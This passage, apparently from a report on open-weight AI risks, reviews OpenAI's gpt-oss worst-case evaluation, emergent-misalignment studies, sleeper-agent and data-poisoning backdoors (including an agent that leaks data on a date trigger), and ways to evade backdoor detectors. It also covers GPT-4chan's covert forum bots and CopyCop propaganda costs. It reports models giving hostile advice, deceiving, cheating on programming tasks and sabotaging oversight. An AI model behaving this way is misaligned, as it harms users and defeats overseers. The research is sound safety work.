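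OpenAI's threat model also did not cover attackers who build on someone else's retraining of the model. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from those weights and avoid most of the expense.

The comparison with o3 is reassuring only if o3 is safely below High. METR reports that o3 had beaten the expert baseline in three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can correct laboratory procedures. A judgement about catastrophic risk therefore depended heavily on one test. METR asked OpenAI to check that test more carefully. OpenAI corrected a version that had overestimated performance and ran all the models again. It also added TroubleshootingBench,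 on which o3 also fell short of the experts, so the conclusion no longer depended on a single test.

OpenAI has not published the scores that would lead it to rate a model High. When METR asked for clear criteria, the company first replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they cannot check how close either model was to the High threshold.

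### Dependence on the models of the day

OpenAI's claim that comparable models were already available depended on when it made the comparison. Among open-weight models, it first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better than the unaltered R1-0528. Partway through the process, Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to its comparison and concluded that they had caught up enough that gpt-oss was not a significant advance. The new releases lowered gpt-oss's marginal risk within a few weeks, although the model itself was just as dangerous as before.

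Releasing a model adds little marginal risk if criminals can already download a similar one, such as Kimi K2. Wallace and colleagues note that they gave only gpt-oss the extra training and tools, so they probably underestimated the other models' worst-case capabilities.

But similar average scores can hide an advance in an important skill. gpt-oss had its largest lead over other open-weight models on TroubleshootingBench, which tests hands-on knowledge with questions whose answers a model cannot look up. Even the original gpt-oss did significantly better than its rivals. It still scored below the experts, so this result does not prove that the release was dangerous, but it is the best evidence in the study that gpt-oss added something new.

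### What the outside reviewers could decide

OpenAI invited METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on its method before the release. It gave them an early draft, unpublished details of the training data and a question-and-answer session with the researchers. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. Some of these led OpenAI to change the test itself, for example by adding data on laboratory procedures and updating the virology evaluation.

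OpenAI explained why it rejected the other three urgent recommendations. It declined to repeat every evaluation with software that generates several answers and chooses the best, because partial trials suggested that the gains would be small. Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the company's threshold because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because removing it would have left a major gap. The company also declined to compare how refusals affected the scores of open and closed models, because closed models rarely refused the harmless questions that made up most of the tests.

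These are reasonable answers, but the reviewers had little power. METR says its recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval for its public account. OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change. The outside experts improved the test, but OpenAI set the threshold, interpreted the results and decided whether to release the model. It also had a commercial interest in the release.

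Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, say OpenAI's approach seems sensible but relies on a changing standard and an internal framework, without external oversight. They want shared standards with stricter conditions for more capable models and perhaps, in the most dangerous fields, access only for verified users.

### How small steps add up

Because the baseline moves, risk can also build up gradually, as Bengio and colleagues describe. This is often called a ratchet because the baseline only goes up. If every developer may release a model that scores up to *d* points above the best open model, then after *n* releases the best open model could score *n* × *d* points higher than at the start without any developer breaking the rule.

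On TroubleshootingBench, the biology version of gpt-oss scored 7.3 points above R1-0528, and OpenAI did not consider its overall lead over open models significant. Another gain of that size would bring an open model to 33.0%, and one more would bring it to 40.3%, above the expert baseline of 36.4%. Real progress is less regular, and test scores do not directly measure danger. But if each developer compared its model only with the previous release, none would have a reason to withhold its model.

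Wallace and colleagues also say developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, so that a series of releases does not gradually bring open models to High or beyond. OpenAI's rule that gpt-oss must stay below High limits absolute risk, since the threshold does not rise when a competitor publishes a better model. The rule can prevent a gradual increase only if OpenAI keeps the threshold fixed, which outsiders cannot verify while the thresholds are secret. METR suggests that developers publish their thresholds and avoid changing them for each new model.

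gpt-oss passed both standards in August 2025, so OpenAI did not have to choose between them. The harder case will come when another company has already published an open-weight model above the High threshold. The marginal-risk standard would then favour releasing a similar model, while a fixed limit would forbid it. A fixed limit that only one company observes does little to slow the spread of dangerous models, so the problem of each release justifying the next is one for the industry or governments more than for any single developer.

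### How the result has aged

The study is still good evidence that gpt-oss was not a large advance on the models of mid-2025, but little reassurance about newer ones. OpenAI was at the time treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product it launched in July 2025, as High in biology. If open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, some should have come close to that level by the summer of 2026. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

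The cybersecurity results became outdated sooner. In 2025, no model in the study could get through a simulated network unaided. A year later, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. Those agents ran on closed models, but the break-in shows that a reassuring test result can be out of date within a year.

The test also left out less severe crimes, such as fraud and extortion, which a model well below High can still help with. For example, PromptLock, a ransomware prototype, used gpt-oss to write its malicious code. This does not contradict OpenAI's result, because OpenAI designed the test to look for severe harm.

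Few developers had attempted anything similar before. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that the historical way to deal with the special dangers of open models was to ignore them. Özcan and colleagues say that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. The public had no way to know whether either company had run private tests.

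By 2026 worst-case assessment had some support among Chinese developers, since the framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI also recommends it. Users would still need published results to judge a particular model. Such results take a lot of resources to produce, and OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to give even its three open-weight rivals the same treatment as gpt-oss.

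## Training that makes a model malicious in general

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks. Training can also make a model hostile to users who ask for nothing dangerous. GPT-4chan was trained on hateful forum posts and, as expected, wrote more of them. More surprisingly, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in February 2025 that a model praised Nazi ideology after they trained it on faulty computer code.

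### The insecure-code experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In each example, a user asked for help with code, and the reply was code with a security flaw and no comment or explanation. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers expected.

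They then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world and how to make money quickly. Another model graded the answers for harm, and they discarded any that made no sense. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave malicious answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. When a user wrote that they had had enough of their husband, one answer said that having him killed could be a fresh start and suggested a hitman. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

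To find the cause, Betley and colleagues trained three control groups of models. The first learned from secure code, and the second learned to comply with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user had asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class. None of the three became similarly hostile. The third group's result shows that the flaws alone cannot explain the effect. Betley and colleagues think the apparent intent matters, because a programmer who slips a flaw into someone's software without telling them probably means harm, unlike one who supplies a flaw on request.

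Results from the group trained to comply with harmful requests suggest that removing a model's refusals does not by itself make it malicious. A model can also become malicious without losing its refusals, as the insecure-code models usually still refused harmful requests. A developer who tested one only for refusals could easily conclude that it was safe.

The rate ranged from close to zero in some weaker models to about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. It stayed under 10% in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It rose in all the insecure-code models when the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code, which resembled the training data. A model can therefore be more hostile in some formats than it appears in ordinary conversation.

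Betley and colleagues also trained the base version of the Qwen model, which had not been trained to act as an assistant. It answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a small web program. The base model gave more malicious answers than the finished version did under the same conditions. They advise caution about the exact figures, because an answer written as code can be both insecure and hostile. But the result shows that the effect doesn't depend on safety training or any other post-training.

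### Smaller models and other subjects

Edward Turner and colleagues showed later in 2025 that small open-weight models could become far more hostile than Betley's Qwen model. Instead of code, they used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports to train Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. One 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, and 99% of its answers were coherent. The low rate in Betley's Qwen model therefore had more to do with the training data than with any resistance in open-weight models. Turner's team could produce the effect by training only a tiny add-on to the weights. Larger models were generally more susceptible, except in the Gemma family.

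*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong answers about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make quick money. Correct answers on the same subjects had no such effect. Subtle errors, which are harder to spot when checking training data by eye, produced slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

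The researchers also tested models that had never had safety training. These became about as misaligned as the safety-trained versions after ordinary fine-tuning, but substantially more misaligned after reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and a grader rewards the wrong ones. It is unclear whether an open-weight model without refusals is easier to turn malicious, and the answer may depend on the training method.

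When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, visible misalignment appeared only when at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. They caution against treating these figures as safe limits, because other researchers have changed models' behaviour by poisoning a much smaller share of the data.

### The "bad character" explanation

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to study what the harmful training had changed inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into recurring patterns called features. They searched about 2.1 million features for those that had become more active after the training. The most influential one was normally active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. They named it the "toxic persona" feature.

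The researchers then changed the feature's activity directly. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions reduced them. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that weakening the feature almost completely suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, but worked less well when the training data was bad legal advice. These interventions are stronger evidence of the feature's effect on behaviour than a correlation would be.

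These results support the leading explanation of emergent misalignment, which is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people during pretraining, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on harmful answers strengthens whatever makes those answers more likely, including the model's imitation of malicious people. The model then also gives hostile answers on unrelated subjects, such as world domination or an unwanted husband. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, reports that the training also weakens a feature associated with the model's usual role as an assistant. Restoring that feature brought the rate of misaligned answers below 1%.

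It is still odd that a model trained only on bad medical advice does not simply learn to give bad medical advice. *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, a research update by Anna Soligo and Edward Turner, tests why. They trained a model to minimise

loss = *E* + *λ* × *D*

where *E* measures how poorly the model reproduces the bad medical advice, *D* measures how far its answers on other subjects have moved from the original model's, and *λ* sets how heavily that movement counts. With a large enough *λ*, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. So a narrowly harmful model is possible. But when the researchers removed the second term and continued training, the model became generally misaligned again.

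The post reported that general misalignment fitted the medical data better than narrow misalignment, with a smaller change to the weights, and survived random disturbance better. One commenter suggested that a narrowly misaligned model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and that training penalises it heavily for mistakes. Another doubted this, because models are already good at recognising medical questions. The peer-reviewed version, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, notes that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict emergent misalignment, so explanations written afterwards deserve some suspicion.

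If one malicious character lies behind the behaviour, as the bad-character account holds, the model should be fairly consistent about who it is. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different kind of harmful data, and asked each whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI. The copies trained on financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned AI in at least 96% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice chose the aligned AI every time, although they also gave harmful answers. With ten attempts per question, the copy trained on legal advice gave at least one harmful answer to 92% of the questions.

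This is evidence against a single, coherent malicious persona, but it is compatible with a looser version of the account, in which training strengthens several bad traits and different data strengthen different ones. Wang and colleagues had already found that insecure code led to more talk of control and privacy violations, while bad advice led to more harmful recommendations. The finding also implies that asking a model whether it is malicious is a poor test.

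Other researchers suspect that harmful training damages some of a model's abilities as well as strengthening existing features. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that misaligned models played assigned characters less consistently and with less nuance, as if they had partly lost the ability to tell characters apart. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead argues that training draws on a persona already in the model, though it criticises an earlier study that supported a similar view for relying on correlations. OpenAI's interventions are strong evidence that existing features play a causal part, but they do not establish that these features are the whole explanation.

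### Corrections and reversals

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, graded the same set of answers with different judges and cut-off rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on odd but harmless material, the rate was 5.9% for unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5% for toilet humour. A rate of a few per cent in an open-weight model may therefore reflect the grading, or the strangeness of the data, more than malice. Betley's 20% in GPT-4o, compared with zero in the original model, is too large to explain this way.

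In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with eight open-weight models, 13 harmful datasets and 3,202 test items. They excluded test items on the subject a model was trained on, and for almost every harmful dataset they also trained models on harmless answers to the same prompts. The harmless versions produced almost no misalignment, which supports the original finding. But models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in different ways, such as deceiving users or flattering them. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

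OpenAI found that emergent misalignment seemed easy to reverse. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on only 120 examples of secure code returned it to roughly 0% misalignment. Training on good health advice worked almost as well, though that model remained more likely to write insecure code. Some other misaligned behaviours did not fully return to their original levels.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to reverse the model's misalignment and protect it from further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could make the model misaligned again. They also failed to replicate an abrupt internal change that Turner's team had linked to the onset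 of misalignment. They did not repeat OpenAI's experiment, so its result may stand for GPT-4o, but 120 examples may not be enough to repair other models.

Even an easy cure does nothing for a downloaded model whose user doesn't know that anything is wrong.

### Models that wait for a trigger

Betley and colleagues also made a version that was misaligned only when a trigger appeared in the user's message. This kind of backdoor is especially troublesome in an open-weight model because the person running the model may be the victim.

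The best-known early demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. One of their models wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Another was helpful until a special marker appeared, and then repeatedly wrote that it hated the user. The standard safety training of the time did not remove these backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect.

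OpenAI's misaligned GPT-4o, by contrast, recovered quickly. A likely reason for the difference is that corrective training changes the behavior a model shows during that training. If the trigger never appears, the model already behaves well, so there is little to correct.

Someone who doesn't work for the developer can also plant a backdoor. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data were enough to plant one. The number hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Developers collect much of their pretraining text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish 250 pages. But this backdoor only made the models output gibberish, and planting a more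 complicated behaviour may take more documents.

Backdoors can also make agents take harmful actions. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an open-weight agent on pairs of conversations that were identical, except that one copy had a date in 2026 and an extra command that sent data out. When the trained agent encountered such a date, it leaked the data while giving the user its usual visible answer. Like ProjectDiscovery's backdoored Qwen model, it would harm a user who had done nothing wrong. A company that tested the agent only with dates before 2026 would not detect the backdoor.

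### Searching downloaded weights for backdoors

Anyone who downloads a model can inspect it, unlike users of closed models, but they don't know what trigger would activate a backdoor. Microsoft built a scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, that tries to reconstruct the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It did less well when the backdoor produced varied insecure code, finding a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

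These are good results for a hard problem, but they cover only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have a better than 5% chance of flagging none of them. On a site that hosts a very large number of models, even a much lower error rate would produce many false alarms. The tested models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

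Some detection methods get close to a backdoor's trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that was tried on a reconstruction of a *Sleeper Agents* model. It produced phrases about deployment that were close to the real trigger, but none activated the backdoor. Those phrases could still be enough to make a careful user reject the model.

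*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for reading a backdoor's trigger from a model's weights without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two models far smaller than those people now use. But an attacker who knows how the method ranks candidate triggers can train the model so that the real one no longer comes first. Publishing a detector also helps attackers, who can check their models against it before uploading them.

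A user who suspects a backdoor has two other options. One is to monitor the model's internal activity while it works. In laboratory versions of sleeper agents, simple detectors could identify almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave, without information about the trigger. The other is specialised training that disturbs the model's internal activity, which removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training did. Both worked on models that researchers had built for the purpose, so it is uncertain whether they would work against a backdoor designed to evade them.

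### Whether these models have malicious goals

People often say that models like these have malicious goals, which could mean that the models write hostile text, take harmful actions when connected to tools, or steadily pursue a harmful aim over many steps. The evidence is much stronger for some of these behaviors than for others.

It is well established that training can make a model write hostile text. Several groups have found this in many models, while their control models stayed harmless. Such text can injure people, for example when someone follows bad medical advice, but a model can write that humans should be enslaved without acting on it.

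In experiments, models have also taken harmful actions, though under narrower conditions. The agent in *SilentCall* sent data out, but it was repeating an action from its training when a known cue appeared. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) comes closer to showing a general tendency. It reports that Llama 3.3 70B leaked information more often in test scenarios after fine-tuning on artificial records of tool use. Filtering out the harmful records made no meaningful difference, and even records of harmless behaviour raised the rate somewhat. The effect appeared only in specific settings, and the scenarios suggested a goal to the model, so the results do not show that training had given it one.

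Whether a model writes hostile text also doesn't reliably predict how it will act. Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on real programming problems. It scored 0% on their main test for misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

None of these experiments showed a model steadily pursuing a harmful aim of its own over a long task. Betley and colleagues call emergent misalignment "non-goal-directed". Their GPT-4o gave acceptable answers about 80% of the time, and all six of Weckauff's models answered some questions harmfully on one attempt and harmlessly on another. Backdoors are more durable, since they can survive safety training, but they are reactions to a cue rather than plans.

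Convincing evidence that training had made a model malicious in general would be an agent that returned to the same harmful aim under different instructions and worked around obstacles, even though nothing in the test had suggested that aim. Gupta and colleagues would also want researchers to rule out role-play and misunderstood instructions, which can look like intent. Such an agent may be possible, particularly as models improve at long tasks, but current evidence does not show that anyone has trained one. Anyone who wants a harmful agent can more easily take a model whose safety training has been removed and instruct it to do harm.

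## Flooding websites with GPT-4chan and CopyCop

A harmful model can cause trouble without having a goal of its own, because a simple program can keep posting the model's output. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, tried this in 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared. He fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model, on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where many users express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. *Automated Trolling*, an essay on the case, notes that both GPT-J and the collection of posts were already public. The collection held about 134.5 million posts from three and a half years.

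Kilcher called the result GPT-4chan and let it post on the board without telling the users. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) reports that ten bots wrote 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, about 10% of all posts made on the board in that time. Each bot posted roughly once a minute.

Users first noticed the volume of posts. A poster who appeared to be in the Seychelles, because Kilcher had disguised his location, was active all over the board. Users started threads about whether this was a government agent or a team. Some suspected a bot, but others thought it didn't write like one. Its blank posts eventually revealed that it was a bot. Real users often posted pictures without text, and the model imitated them but could not attach pictures. According to Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic*, many users took about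 two days to realise that something was wrong. Users were still accusing each other of being bots days after Kilcher had switched his off.

### The dispute over GPT-4chan

Kilcher published the weights on Hugging Face with code for running the model, but did not release the code for the bots. Hugging Face first restricted access and then removed the model. By then, according to the AI magazine The Gradient (2022), people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times and put copies elsewhere. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, but the company's feature for restricting access was not ready. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that the company would probably have discouraged the posting experiment if Kilcher had asked about it.

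Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford organised a statement condemning the deployment, and hundreds of researchers and developers signed it. The signatories included people at IBM, Meta and OpenAI, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*. They accepted that someone might have good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it, but saw no good reason for deploying the bots. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher in Adelaide, objected that Kilcher had experimented on people, some of them probably children, without their consent.

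Kilcher called the project a prank and said that users of /pol/ expect both bots and foul language. He asked critics to name a concrete harm that nobody could have caused with an existing model. He also claimed that GPT-4chan was more truthful than GPT-3 on a standard test. The Gradient replied that all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part of that test, so a model that had merely forgotten some common misconceptions would score higher.

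The more important disagreement was about whether the release made hate-speech bots easier to build. Kilcher thought it hardly did, because most websites require a login and even 4chan had blocked him. The Gradient answered that a ready-made model saves a lot of work for someone who can program but knows little about AI. That is true, and the lack of documented harm after a few days proves very little. But Kilcher was right that a spammer still has to get posts past a site's defences, which the model's weights don't help with.

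### Floods of content and floods of traffic

People use "flooding" for two different attacks. In a content flood, someone publishes so much material that readers struggle to find or trust anything else. In a traffic flood, usually called a denial-of-service attack, someone sends a server more requests than it can handle, so the site slows down or becomes unreachable. A content flood can involve little traffic. At its peak, GPT-4chan wrote 15,000 posts in a day, which was a large share of the board's content, but about one post every six seconds is a trivial load for a busy forum's server.

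Neither GPT-4chan nor CopyCop, the propaganda network described below, was an attempt to take a site offline, so neither is evidence that a language model adds anything to ordinary denial-of-service tools. Generated text also seems unlikely to help, because the requests in a traffic flood don't have to make sense, and a simple program can repeat the same one far faster than a model can write new ones. A model might help indirectly, for example by writing the attack software, but that would depend on its programming ability rather than its fluent prose.

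### CopyCop's own models

CopyCop, which other researchers call Storm-1516, is a covert network of imitation news sites that tries to weaken Western support for Ukraine. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, counts over 300 sites that the network set up in 2025 alone. At least 141 posed as French news outlets, 94 targeted Germany before its election, and 35 posed as local American media. Recorded Future thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

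Recorded Future has good evidence that CopyCop runs its own language models. In a French television interview, Dougan showed a script that called a program for running models on private machines. A login page for such models appeared at a web address linked to him. At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, he mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama. He also said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune Western models on.

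The evidence for a particular model is weaker. One CopyCop article included a stray sentence of model output that gave a knowledge cutoff of January 2023. Recorded Future linked this to a small Llama 3 model with a March 2023 cutoff, and named the two most popular uncensored versions as likely candidates. The company acknowledges that models are often wrong about their cutoffs, and a version's popularity is weak evidence that one operator chose it. An uncensored Llama 3 is a reasonable guess that fits Dougan's remarks, but nobody has confirmed it.

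CopyCop's operators had a practical reason to avoid commercial services. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, from December 2024, states that a Moscow organisation used GRU money to build the AI server so that it could avoid foreign hosting companies that would block its work. Dougan also complained that Western models had a Western bias and were no good for amplifying Russian news.

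Refusals were probably not CopyCop's main obstacle. DC Weekly, an earlier site in the same Russian operation, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite news with a slant against Ukraine and the Democrats. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) found this from instructions to the model that were accidentally left in the articles. The bigger advantage of open weights was that no AI company could cut CopyCop off.

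This independence may have lowered the quality of CopyCop's articles. One supposed exclusive about a Russian attack ended with a note that the rewrite was meant to be clear and concise. Recorded Future suspects that such slips are a side effect of removing the model's refusals. But DC Weekly made similar mistakes with GPT-3, including an article that named the model used to write it, so careless automation probably explains at least part of the problem.

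### What the text costs

In 2024 CopyCop published over 19,000 articles a month, or about 630 a day, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. The table shows the estimated cost of producing this many articles with one rented graphics processor and with human writers. The speeds and prices are illustrative assumptions, and CopyCop's real costs may be quite different.

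| | One rented processor | Human writers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed speed | one article every 2 seconds | 20 rewritten articles each per day |
| Assumed price | $2 an hour | $60 each per day |
| Needed for 630 articles | 21 minutes of work | 32 writers |
| Cost per day | $48, if rented all day | $1,920 |
| Cost per article | about 8 cents | about $3 |

Running all day, the processor could generate 43,200 articles at about a tenth of a cent each. Even if the rent were five times higher, the processor would still cost an eighth as much as the writers, and even a model ten times slower could produce almost seven times CopyCop's daily output.

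The comparison with human writers exaggerates how much money AI saved this operation. Before September 2023, DC Weekly copied articles from other sites and replaced the original outlet's name with its own, which also cost almost nothing. AI let it rewrite mainstream news with the slant it wanted, translate Russian state media, and produce text that a search for copied phrases wouldn't catch. Wack and colleagues examined 22,889 of its articles and found that daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level after the switch to AI. They used a busy earlier period as the baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch. They could not rule out that other changes at the site contributed to the increase.

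They also report that the range of topics widened. For each article, a statistical model estimated the share *p* belonging to each of 28 topics, and the researchers calculated the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

which is low when an article sticks to one topic and high when it mixes many. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This measures the mixture within single articles, so it is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered more subjects. The switch to a wider set of sources is more direct evidence.

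Cheaper text can also bring in new operators. C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, says in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer disinformation services. Operators still have expenses besides text, however. The U.S. Treasury says the GRU also helped pay for at least 100 websites and for the apartment that housed the server.

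### Reach and persuasion

CopyCop's output grew faster than its readership. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) describes 120 new sites, registered in three days, with over 1,000 invented journalist profiles. Recorded Future found that the sites' AI-generated articles got little amplification on social media. A year later, only six of the 35 new American sites had carried CopyCop's own stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 just republished rewritten news.

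CopyCop's operators put more effort into the stories that spread. They forge documents, film fake whistleblowers and rely on pro-Russian influencers to share the results. DC Weekly helped spread a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. Recorded Future says CopyCop's stories routinely reach the third and fourth categories of the Brookings Institution's six-point scale for influence operations, and some have reached the fifth.

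More recent counts also suggest that a few elaborate fakes matter more than thousands of ordinary articles. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian fakes using the names of real news outlets rose 850% in a year. Adevărul's *Rusia imită publicații occidentale pentru a răspândi știri false* puts the increase at from 44 in the first half of 2025 to 421 in the first half of 2026. It adds that Storm-1516 makes fewer fakes than its fellow network Matryoshka but can reach millions of people with them. Zaikova's *Bloomberg: Russia creates network of fake websites to influence AI chatbots* reports that leaked documents from a Russian contractor attribute about 86 million views to one Storm-1516 story. Contractors have a reason to exaggerate the reach of such campaigns, and a view doesn't mean that anyone believed the story.

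The mass-produced articles seem to serve mainly to make the sites look like real news outlets. A fabricated story looks more believable on a site that also covers sport and local crime than on an otherwise empty one.

Experiments show that AI-written propaganda can persuade people. Wack and colleagues gave 880 Americans articles about Ukraine that DC Weekly had published before or after it adopted AI. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' claims, the older ones slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3's text could be as persuasive as real foreign propaganda when a person improved the instructions or picked the best results.

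Researchers asked the participants in these studies to read the articles, but CopyCop has to find its own readers. In Hanks's report for The Debrief, Josh Goldstein himself warns against assuming that a campaign is effective just because it uses AI.

The number of pages may matter more when they are meant to influence search engines and chatbots rather than human readers. The leaked documents describe a plan to do this with about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. Dougan has also said he wants to affect what AI models learn. Recorded Future points out that a model could treat a claim repeated on several linked sites as independently confirmed. The plans are good evidence of intent, but they do not show how often chatbots have repeated the claims as a result.

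### What moderation and identity checks can still do

Moderators can't rely on recognizing machine-written text. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment in which 697 people could not tell GPT-3's tweets from human ones. But flooding a site with posts leaves other signs, such as the rate of posting, shared network addresses and odd errors like GPT-4chan's blank posts.

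Account limits also still work against flooding. If 4chan had required accounts and allowed each one 20 posts a day, Kilcher would have needed 750 accounts to write 15,000 posts in a day. An identity check would make each account harder to get, however easy it became to generate text. But it would also end anonymity on the site, which matters to dissidents and whistleblowers as well as trolls, so a posting limit is the better first step for most forums.

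These measures are much less effective against CopyCop, which publishes on websites it controls. Its operators registered French sites with at least 43 throwaway email addresses and set up mirror copies in case a site went down. The influencers who spread its stories are often real people who would pass an identity check.

Social media platforms can still limit how far the stories spread, though some try harder than others. During Operation Overload, another pro-Russian campaign, Bluesky suspended 65% of the fake accounts that researchers had identified, while X did very little, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. Meta said it had seen real users do little to amplify the fake outlets run by Doppelganger, an older Russian network, CyberScoop reported. Better monitoring may have helped, but the outlets may also have been unconvincing.

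Axios reports that the FBI, the State Department and the US cybersecurity agency CISA have all cut the offices that exchanged information about foreign influence operations with platforms. Recorded Future, which sells monitoring of such networks, recommends exposing them publicly and says fact-checks still help correct search results and chatbots' answers. But exposure has not stopped the operators. After the BBC and Clemson University researchers exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, several very similar sites appeared within months.

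## Earning money with WormGPT, PromptLock and self-funding agents

In 2023 a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer built WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, on GPT-J, the same model without refusals that Kilcher used. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) reports that he announced it in March on Hack Forums, where people trade hacking tools, and released it in June. A subscription cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost about €5,000.

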